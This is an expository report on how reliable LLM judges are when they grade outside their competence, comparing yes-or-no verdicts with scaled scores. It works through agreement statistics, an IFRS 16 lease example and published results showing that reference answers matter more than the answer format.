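# Reliability of yes-or-no LLM judgements outside the model's competence, compared with open-ended grading

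## LLM judges and how their reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate an output, such as an exam answer, a summary or a medical note, written by a person or another model. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many older automatic metrics only measure how many words an output shares with a reference answer. These judges now grade work in medicine, law and finance, where the model may have less knowledge than the specialists it stands in for.

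One possible safeguard is to ask the judge only yes-or-no questions. The theory is that binary judgements, such as correct or incorrect, are more reliable than open-ended grading, in which the judge rates overall quality and no single answer or fixed list of requirements determines the grade. This is plausible but hard to test as stated, because "binary" and "reliable" can each mean several things, and experimental results differ depending on which meaning is used.

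### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function that takes the item to evaluate, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result, which may be a label, a score or a ranking, and sometimes an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used short prompts to test judges on BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with reference answers by financial professionals. In the plainest prompt, the judge receives a question and one answer, and must identify any mistakes and give a verdict of correct or incorrect in a fixed, machine-readable format. Another version adds the reference answer and the instruction that "the reference answer is always correct".

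Both of those prompts are pointwise, meaning the judge evaluates one output on its own. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Listwise judging extends this to ranking a whole set. Pairwise judging suits small differences that are hard to put a number on, but its verdicts are only relative, so the preferred output may still be wrong. A pairwise verdict has two possible values, A or B, but this report doesn't count it as a binary judgement because it doesn't establish whether either output meets any standard.

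Scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score output A at 5 and output B at 4 and still prefer B in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Some judges also favour whichever output is in a particular position. Krumdick and colleagues ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the two verdicts differed.

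### Three things that "binary" runs together

One BFF-Bench question concerns IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. On 1 April 2023 a business leases telephones for two years. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on 31 March in both 2024 and 2025. What is the effect on its financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2023?

The reference answer uses an exemption in IFRS 16 that lets a business spread the lease payments for low-value assets, such as telephones, over the lease as an expense. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for the year is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875. The business has paid only $3,000 of this, so it records the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense, meaning a cost that it has incurred but not yet paid.

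Now suppose that a model has answered the question, and that someone asks a judge about the answer in three different ways.

To answer "Is this answer correct?", the judge needs most of what an accountant would need. It must know that the exemption exists, that it covers telephones and that the expense is recorded as time passes, not when cash is paid, and it must check the arithmetic. A judge without that knowledge can assess little beyond how the answer looks, and an answer that wrongly books the $3,000 payment as the year's whole expense can look professional.

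A judge asked "Does it state an accrued expense of $4,875?" only has to find the figure and recognise that the answer presents it as an accrual, perhaps in other words. It doesn't have to apply IFRS 16, because the person who wrote the question has already done the accounting.

Rating an answer from 1 to 10 requires everything that judging its correctness does, plus a standard for converting faults into points. The judge has to decide, for example, whether an answer with the right method but the wrong number of months deserves a 7 or a 3, and how much a clear explanation should count. Two accountants who agree on every fact of the case could therefore give different scores.

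These questions differ in their answer format, in how narrow they are, and in whether the judge or the prompt supplies the expertise. Two more questions, in the last rows below, show that these properties can vary separately.

| Question to the judge | Form of the answer | What it covers | Source of the accounting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer correct? | Yes or no | The whole answer | The judge |
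| Does it state an accrued expense of $4,875? | Yes or no | One figure | The prompt |
| Rate this answer from 1 to 10 | Score | The whole answer, including its presentation | The judge |
| Does it choose a treatment that IFRS 16 allows? | Yes or no | One step | The judge |
| Rate from 1 to 10 how closely it follows this reference working | Score | The whole working | The prompt |

Comparing the $4,875 question with the 1-to-10 rating changes all three properties at once. If the yes-or-no version does better, the cause may be the two possible answers, the single figure or the accountant. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) makes a related distinction between who does the grading and what the answer is graded against: nothing, a reference answer, general criteria, task-specific criteria, or another answer.

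The narrow question can also misjudge an answer, because its reliability depends on what the expert chose to check. An answer that reaches $4,875 through faulty working passes, whereas the BFF-Bench annotators had instructions to mark such an answer incorrect. The standard permits the simplified treatment but doesn't require it, so an answer that competently used the ordinary lease treatment would fail the $4,875 test, though an accountant might well defend it.

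### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated judgements, or different judges, give the same verdict. Validity is whether the verdict measures what it is meant to, and researchers usually test it by comparing judges with experts. A judge that believed lease expense equals cash paid would mark the $4,875 answer wrong every time, so it would be perfectly reliable despite its mistake. Taking a majority vote over several runs, a common way to make a judge more consistent, would not help, because voting reduces random variation but does not correct a misconception that affects every run.

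Real LLM judges can be highly repeatable and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, had the highest test–retest reliability among the judges for which it was measured, 0.992 out of 1. Yet on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time when pairs were shown in both orders, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a harder set labelled for objective correctness, it matched 64.5% of the labels, where random guessing would match about half. Position bias doesn't lower test–retest reliability because the judge repeats it from run to run. The researchers also ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output and so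 makes high repeatability rather easy to achieve.

Small judges that score on a scale can also be consistent without agreeing closely with humans. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. The models gave exactly the same score all three times for 92.3% and 97.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.340 and 0.275. Disagreement among the humans cannot explain the low correlations, because the nine annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average.

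LLM judges can also agree with one another and still be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three senior law students rate legal analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. When rating how comprehensive each step of the analysis was, the models had an agreement of 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance and allows more than two raters, while the students had 0.09. But each model's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations are probably low partly because the students rated nearly everything 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation for any judge to track. Even so, agreement among three models is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share the same biases.

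A more direct test of validity is to edit the output and check whether the verdict changes. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit alters only the surface, and must change it when a minimal edit alters the substance. In the lease example, the verdict should change if $4,875 is replaced with $7,875, but not if the explanation is only reworded. Across seven judges and four domains, judges that scored 0.945 out of 1 for stability under surface edits scored only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. Much of their apparent stability may therefore come from failing to detect changes.

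### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of validity is raw agreement, the share of cases in which judge and expert give the same verdict. It makes judges look better than they are whenever one verdict is common. Suppose experts mark 100 answers and find 70 correct. The judge passes 65 of the correct answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
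| Correct answers | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Judge and experts agree on 65 + 15 = 80 answers, or 80%. A judge that passed everything without reading it would reach 70%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the two sides agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each side says "correct". Here the experts say "correct" 70% of the time and the judge 80%, so by chance both would pass an answer in 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of cases and both would fail it in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. That makes p_e 0.62, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. The judge's agreement with the experts is thus a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

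Published agreement figures also need to be corrected for chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found agreement between LLM judges and experts of 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. One of the studies reviewed had raw agreement of 0.80, the same as in the example, and a kappa of 0.59. Its kappa is higher than the example's because its chance agreement works out at about 51%, compared with 62% in the example.

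Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. For example, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance agreement, which they give as the reason, cannot explain the whole gap. If the three labels (A, B or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. The more likely explanation is that their raw figure excludes cases that humans called ties, while their kappa includes them.

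Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case has the same label. The three law students in the study by Raina and colleagues also marked whether each required step of the legal analysis was present. All three agreed on 97% of these marks, yet a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14. Almost every step was present, so the agreement expected by chance was already very high, and a few disagreements were enough to make kappa low. A low kappa on such lopsided data may reflect the imbalance in labels more than the raters' reliability, so the full table of counts is useful too.

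The counts also show the direction of the errors, which kappa does not. The judge in the example fails one correct answer in 14 but passes half of the wrong ones. This tendency to pass bad outputs is called leniency. It leads the judge to report a pass rate of 80% when the true rate is 70%. Statistical correction can reduce this distortion when the judge's error rates are known.

Macro-F1 also keeps the more common verdict from dominating. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with the share of true cases it caught. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two verdicts' scores. In the example, F1 is 0.87 for "correct" and 0.60 for "wrong", so macro-F1 is 0.73. The judge that passes everything gets 0.41.

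Scores on a scale need other measures. Rank correlation, most often Spearman's, compares the order in which judge and expert place the outputs. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's, in points on the scale. Nagl observes that correlation can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high. Such an error doesn't affect the ranking but can change who passes. In Tiwari's experiment, the 8-billion-parameter judge had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points out of 100 and scored answers 23.0 points too high on average, so most of its error was overscoring. Subtracting a constant from every score would remove much of this error but leave the judge's rank correlation of 0.258 unchanged.

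### Testing whether a question lies outside the judge's competence

A question is outside the judge's competence when the judge cannot answer it correctly itself, or when it belongs to a field in which the judge lacks an expert's knowledge. If a question has a right answer, researchers can check this by having the judge answer it. Krumdick and colleagues had their models answer the questions first, and experts marked the answers. They then sorted each judge's verdicts by whether its own answer had been right, and the study's main result depends on this split. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did best on BFF-Bench with 68.1% correct, so nearly a third of the questions were outside its competence. For Yi 1.5 34B, a weaker judge, the share was almost two thirds.

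*S2J* (2025) also tests judging with the true answer in the prompt. One 32-billion-parameter judge solved 64.1% of problems from three academic test sets. Its judgements were correct 70.0% of the time without the true answer and 94.3% with it, which gives a rough idea of how much of its error came from not knowing the answer. But it also misjudged 24.3% of the problems that it could solve.

No such test exists for a legal essay or a treatment plan with several defensible versions. An LLM judge of such work is usually measured by how well it agrees with experts, but experts also disagree with each other. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 law exam scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. The judge's measured reliability therefore depends heavily on which experts it is compared with. One medical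 judge covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

The limits of an LLM judge's competence also shift with each generation of models. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark the correct answer, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.487 for GPT-4.1, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the three OpenAI models barely improved from one to the next, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

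Models have improved just as much in accounting. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from recent Japanese certification exams, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.1% on the exam for certified public accountants and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8%. A question like the one about the telephone lease is probably now within the competence of the best judges. But the same two models scored 79.4% and 73.7% on the tax exam. Qwen3.8 Flash, a far cheaper model of the kind people often choose for bulk grading, scored 65.9% in accounting and 28.8% in tax.

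## Whether a yes-or-no answer is more reliable than a score

A fair test of the answer form keeps the judge, the question and the outputs the same, and changes only the answers the judge may give. It also matters whether the judge answers yes or no directly or gives a score that someone then converts to pass or fail at a cut-off.

### Arguments for and against two values

The main practical argument for binary judgements is that the steps between scores are hard to define consistently. According to hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), part of a guide to evaluating AI systems, the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective and varies between annotators, who also tend to pick middle values to avoid hard decisions. A 1-to-5 scale has four boundaries to define, and raters can disagree at each of them, while a yes-or-no question has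 only one. The guide recommends adding up several yes-or-no checks to track gradual improvement.

A yes-or-no judgement discards information, because an answer that narrowly misses the standard gets the same "no" as a nonsensical one. The cut-off may also be arbitrary. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a statistics note for medical researchers, warns that there is generally no good reason to suppose that a measurement divides naturally into two groups. This objection is weaker when the question has a natural dividing line, such as whether an answer states $4,875. It is stronger for a legal essay, where nothing marks the point at which the essay becomes good enough.

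Forcing a choice can also hide the judge's doubts. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges assess whether AI agents use software tools correctly by answering 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers converted these verdicts to binary by changing every 0.5 to whichever value matched the correct label. The new ranking of the judges had a correlation of only 0.03 with the old one, and the researchers recommend keeping three levels. Their conversion rule explains much of this result, since a judge that answered 0.5 every time would get a perfect score. The test therefore shows that the treatment of doubtful cases can determine which judge looks best, but it doesn't show that judges do worse when asked yes or no.

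### How much information a cut-off discards

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much correlation is lost when normally distributed scores are split into two categories. If a judge's score X and an expert's score Y are jointly normal, in standard units, with correlation r, then Y equals rX plus a remainder that is independent of X. If X is then converted to pass or fail, the remainder is also independent of that verdict, so the verdict's correlation with Y is r times its correlation with X. For a cut at the median, the verdict's correlation with X is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so its correlation with Y is about 0.80r.

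For a cut anywhere else, the multiplier is h / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs on one side of the cut and h is the height of the normal curve at that point. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle:

| Position of the cut | Share of outputs that pass | Multiplier | A correlation of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 0.76 | 0.46 |
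| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 0.52 | 0.31 |

If the expert also gives only pass or fail, and both sets of scores are split at the median, Cohen multiplies the correlation by 0.637. This works well for the weak correlations common in psychology but overstates the loss for strong ones, since two perfectly correlated scores would still produce identical verdicts. The exact result is (2/π) arcsin r, so a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.59 rather than the 0.51 that Cohen's multiplier gives.

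Under Cohen's assumptions, a researcher needs 84 cases with full scores to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and 133 after a median split. These figures contradict one of hamel.dev's arguments, that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. Ordinary random noise in the scores doesn't remove the advantage of full scores, because noise lowers the correlation and the split then lowers it further.

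But splitting scores into two categories can help when the noise is mostly at one end of the scale. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* concerns a clinical scale for patients' response to lithium. In simulated data with reliable ratings at only one end, a split towards that end gave more statistical power than the full scores, but a split at the median did not.

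LLM judges may have lopsided scales of this kind. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) uses a three-point scale for its judge because of a result from ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of questions about meeting transcripts. GPT-4 scored answers in that benchmark from 1 to 10 using a detailed rubric, but its scores separated only three groups: answers that a human rater had scored 1 or 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. Answers that the human considered passable got much the same scores from GPT-4 as those the human considered excellent. The rubric was probably not the cause, because crowd workers used it too, and their average scores rose more evenly with the human rater's.

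A pass mark at a human score of 6 would lose little information about the answers above it, since such a judge could not rank them anyway. But it would merge two lower groups that the judge could tell apart. The finding therefore supports using three values instead of ten, but not two instead of three. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and current judges may distinguish more levels.

### Why fewer values produce more agreement

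Two raters who answer at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, a fifth of the time on a five-point scale and a tenth of the time on a ten-point scale. Raw agreement therefore tends to rise as the scale gets shorter, even if the judges are no better.

*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how chatbots use long-term memories, includes a small test in which three judges scored 30 samples with rubrics of 5 to 10 points. The judges agreed exactly on 40.0% of samples with the 5-point rubric and 13.3% with the 10-point one. But the variance of their scores, adjusted for the length of the scale, was only slightly higher with 10 points (0.088 against 0.073). Relative to the range, the judges were about as far apart on both rubrics, and they gave the same score more often on the 5-point one because it had fewer values to choose from.

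In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale. They gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged to separate the effect of the wording from the judge's randomness. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded.

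Across the 19 judges that were steady enough to assess, rewording lowered agreement on coherence by an average of 18.1 percentage points. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Nearly three-fifths of the instability came from the number of ratings the judges could choose from, though a different cutoff between "high" and "low" would have given a different share.

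The judges never answered a binary question about coherence. The researchers relabelled ratings that the judges had already given, so this is weaker evidence for binary judgements than it looks. After relabelling, a change from 4 to 5 disappears, while a change from 3 to 4 becomes a complete reversal. Most of the original disagreements were one-point moves, each a quarter of the scale's range. If all of them had been one-point moves, the extra disagreement would have shifted ratings by about 4.5% of the range on average, compared with 7.4% for the binary version. Changes were rarer with two values, but each was more serious. A developer who averages thousands of ratings can tolerate many small shifts, but a reversal is unacceptable when one verdict decides whether a student passes.

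Few of the judges were accurate on this task, however stable they were. Only six of the 25 gave the exact human coherence rating more than 40% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it 34.8% of the time.

When judges answer yes or no directly, the wording of the prompt can matter more than it does for a scale. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) compared judges with human assessors on whether a document was relevant to a search query. For one model, using prompts written by people, agreement averaged 0.270 for binary judgements and 0.215 for grades from 0 to 3, but the variance was 0.098 for the binary judgements and 0.001 for the grades. This may be because a prompt that only asks whether a document is relevant leaves the judge to decide how relevant it must be to get a yes, and small changes in wording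 move that threshold.

### Comparisons of longer scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of scales. Twelve graduate students and six models each scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. It did not include a two-point scale.

The paper's main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The average distance between the two scores was also smallest on 0–5, at 11.1% of the range.

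The study's design doesn't show that coarser scales are better, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone scoring from 0 to 5 could give a 3.7. The researchers allowed this to separate the effect of the numerical range from the effect of the number of available values. The 0–100 scale also didn't do worst, as we would expect if coarseness were the cause. The researchers attribute the differences to how raters calibrate themselves to a range, but they didn't test why 0–5 would suit raters best.

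The human raters may account for much of the poor result on 0–10. The models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two, while the humans agreed less. The drop was mainly among the six men, whose reliability as a group was 0.836 on 0–10 and about 0.90 on the other scales. The six women's reliability hardly changed between 0–5 and 0–10. The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 was better for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 0–10 was better on MT-Bench's chatbot answers. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

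The rating task made a far larger difference. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the panel of models was 0.969 for sentence similarity and 0.573 for summaries, while the human panel reached 0.978 and 0.930. The human panel had a slight advantage because it averaged twelve raters rather than six, which removes more noise. But the standard correction for panel size implies that six humans would still have reached about 0.87 on the summaries, so summaries can be rated more consistently than the models rated them.

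Changing the scale can also change which outputs a judge prefers, especially when the task is open-ended and the judge is weak. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B had a self-consistency of 0.868. The much smaller Mistral 7B had 0.479 on MT-Bench but 0.972 when rating how toxic a text was.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, approached scale length through a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each mark as evidence about something hidden, such as a student's ability. Here the hidden quantity is the quality of an output, θ. The probability that a judge gives it a score of at least k is

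P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))).

The threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher, and α is how sharply the judge separates outputs on either side of it. A five-point scale has four thresholds and a binary scale has one. After fitting this model to a judge's scores, the researchers calculated marginal reliability, which is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is real variation rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They treat 0.7 as acceptable.

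Seven judges rated chatbot replies for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. Marginal reliability, averaged over all judges and criteria, was 0.80 on the original three-point scale and 0.93 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale also gave 0.93, but the results varied more between judges.

Two other criteria in the same data had binary scales. Reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53 for whether a reply was understandable, and 0.70 to 0.73 for whether it used a given fact. Choi and colleagues didn't test these criteria on a longer scale, so the low values may come from the criteria rather than the binary scale. The reliability measure also tends to favour longer scales, because each additional threshold narrows the range where θ can be. θ comes from the judge's own scores, so the measure does not assess validity.

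### A direct yes or no against a score with a cut-off

*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a fair test. Its tool, Muse, assigns codes (theme labels) to excerpts from interviews, social media posts and other texts. GPT-4o decided whether a code applied to an excerpt, either by answering yes or no or by rating the excerpt's relevance from 1 to 10. The team converted the ratings to yes or no and compared both versions with human coders' decisions.

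The best kappa was 0.545 for ratings and 0.518 for direct answers, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. The team also varied the number of examples in the prompt, the number of excerpts per prompt and whether the model gave an explanation before its answer. The two answer forms can be compared under the same settings in ten combinations. Ratings did better in seven of them, and their average lead was 0.012.

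For each code, the team chose the rating cut-off that gave the highest kappa against the human labels, and then reported that kappa. The direct answers had no equivalent adjustment, so the comparison favoured the ratings. In a larger evaluation, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.536 with a separate cut-off for each code and 0.461 with one cut-off for all of them. The 0.075 difference is about six times the ratings' average lead over direct answers, so direct answers might have done just as well as ratings with a fixed cut-off.

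The main advantage of a score may be that users can move the cut-off afterwards. Matveyenko and colleagues also mapped the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" onto a 1-to-10 range. With a separate cut-off for each code, these scores also did better than plain yes-or-no answers, though not as well as direct ratings. But users need labelled examples to find the right cut-off, which is often not where they would expect. The best single cut-off was 8 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5, so a user who chose 6 as the pass mark would have accepted too many excerpts.

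LLM judges of search results are also more lenient when they answer yes or no directly. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found higher kappa for binary judgements than for grades, as expected when there are fewer ways to disagree. But when the grades were converted to binary using the standard cut-off, which counts the top two of four grades as relevant, the judges overrated documents less often than when they answered directly. A judge answering directly may also accept documents that merely touch on the subject. If so, the problem is that the direct question leaves "relevant" undefined, and defining it in the prompt might remove much of the difference.

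### The answer form and missing knowledge

On this evidence, choosing between a yes-or-no answer and a score has little effect by itself on a judge's validity. In the Muse experiments, the choice changed kappa by about 0.01 on average. By comparison, kappa averaged 0.23 on codes about sentiment or intent, such as hate speech, and a group of three models reached 0.71 on codes with clear definitions. Judgements with two possible values produce fewer disagreements than those with five or ten, but much of that reduction comes simply from having fewer values to choose from.

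None of these experiments sorted the verdicts by whether the judge could have answered the question itself. Most of the material was chatbot conversation, summaries, search results and social media, where specialist knowledge matters less than it does in accounting or medicine. There is little reason to expect the answer format to make up for missing knowledge. A judge that misunderstands lease accounting will reject a correct answer if asked for a yes or no, and give it a low mark if asked for a score. When Li, Zhao and colleagues examined the largest disagreements between models and humans, they found that the model had typically missed one factual claim or niche detail, and the pattern was the same on all three scales.

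A scale could still be useful outside the judge's competence if the judge gave middling scores when it didn't know, because a person could then check those cases. The evidence is mixed. *AgentJudgeBench* interprets the 0.5 verdicts as a sign of real uncertainty. But in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, every model's average confidence in its binary judgements was above 95%, whether the judgements were right or wrong, and the pattern for grades was similar. A direct test would be to have one judge mark the BFF-Bench answers both with a yes or no and on a scale, then compare the verdicts separately for the questions the judge had itself answered correctly and incorrectly.

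## Judging whether an answer is correct without an answer key

Giving a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer is correct can take as much knowledge as answering the original question, as with the telephone lease. Without an answer key, the judge has to recall the right answer, work it out, or find a fault in the answer it is given. It can spot some faults without special knowledge, such as a mistake in adding up the payments, but it has to know an accounting rule to notice that an answer breaks it.

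A judge might still be better at checking answers than at producing them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, that producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities while checking requires testing only one candidate. Anyone with a reliable checker could also produce answers by testing candidates until one passed, so checking is easier only because it avoids this search. The advantage should disappear when there are few candidates. For example, "Does the exemption cover telephones?" has two possible answers, so a judge that can reliably check either one can already answer the question.

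### Questions that the judge got wrong

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges can mark answers to questions they can't answer themselves. They used the 160 questions in BFF-Bench and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the answer key for those 40, and the researchers first had to fix 15 answers that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. In one, a sign error led GPT-4 to conclude that the points (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) lie on a line, when they form a triangle with an area of 3.

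Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers, and each answer received three human labels of correct, incorrect or not sure. The three labels agreed on correct or incorrect for 54% of the answers. The researchers set aside the 14% with no majority for either and kept the other 1,036 for the judges to mark one at a time. They released the labelled answers as a dataset called VERDICTS.

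Five of the six models then served as judges. Each wrote out its reasoning before judging an answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers took the majority verdict of five runs. They tested three versions of the prompt, one with no reference answer, one with the judge's own answer to the question, and one with a reference answer written by a human. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

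| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
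| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.16 without a reference and 0.13 with its own answer as the reference. With margins of error of 0.14, these verdicts were hardly better than chance, even though the judge only had to choose between two words. A human reference raised its kappa to 0.81. The other judges show the same pattern, though Yi 1.5 34B agreed so poorly with the human labels on questions it had answered correctly that its agreement could not fall much further on the ones it had got wrong.

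With the human reference, GPT-4o's kappa was higher on questions it had got wrong (0.81) than on those it had got right (0.59). The likely cause is the mix of answers, not a difference in how much the reference helped. Other models probably also did well on the questions GPT-4o got right, and kappa tends to be lower when one label dominates. F1 scores for the two groups were nearly the same, at 0.84 and 0.86.

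The judges' agreement with the human annotators recovered once they received a reference answer, which is good evidence that they had mainly lacked the answer. Questions that a judge gets wrong may also be harder to mark for other reasons, such as long calculations, but a reference would not remove those difficulties. The size of the recovery is probably overstated, because the annotators had the same reference answers and were told to treat them as correct. Judges and annotators would therefore tend to agree even where a reference was wrong.

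Giving the judge a reference answer mattered more than using a stronger judge. Across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them. Rewording the prompt made little difference. With a second version of the prompt, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong was 0.10 without a reference and 0.67 with a human one.

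Pairwise judging didn't solve the problem either. The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one and asked the judge which was correct. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. With its own answer as the reference, the figures were 0.86 and 0.16. Using a wrong answer as the reference may therefore have made its judgements worse, although the margins of error overlap.

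We would expect kappas near zero if a judge without a reference works out its own answer and compares others with it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges often do this. Suppose a judge has the wrong answer to a question and marks ten answers, three correct and seven wrong. Two of the wrong answers contain the judge's own mistake. If the judge passes only answers that match its own, it passes those two and fails the other eight, including all three correct ones. It agrees with the experts on five of the ten answers, which gives a kappa of −0.32. Most of the real judges did somewhat better, presumably because they also caught some faults that can be seen without knowing the answer.

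### Wrong references and self-preference

A reference is useful only if it is correct. To test this, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and compared several kinds of reference across all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed were correct. The margins of error overlap, so checking a model's answers may work about as well as writing a key from scratch. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from a different question.

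The researchers also edited the human references to introduce an error that changed the final answer. These wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, well below the result with no reference. The drop partly shows that the judges followed their instructions. The prompt stated that the reference was always correct, so a judge that followed the prompt would have marked nearly every correct answer wrong.

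GPT-4o sometimes did not follow the reference answer it was given. One wrong reference confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts, an American type of savings account. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed a correct answer that contradicted the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found, across four datasets, that even strong judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. This can keep a correct answer from being marked wrong because of a bad reference, but a judge that learned something false may also overrule a correct reference.

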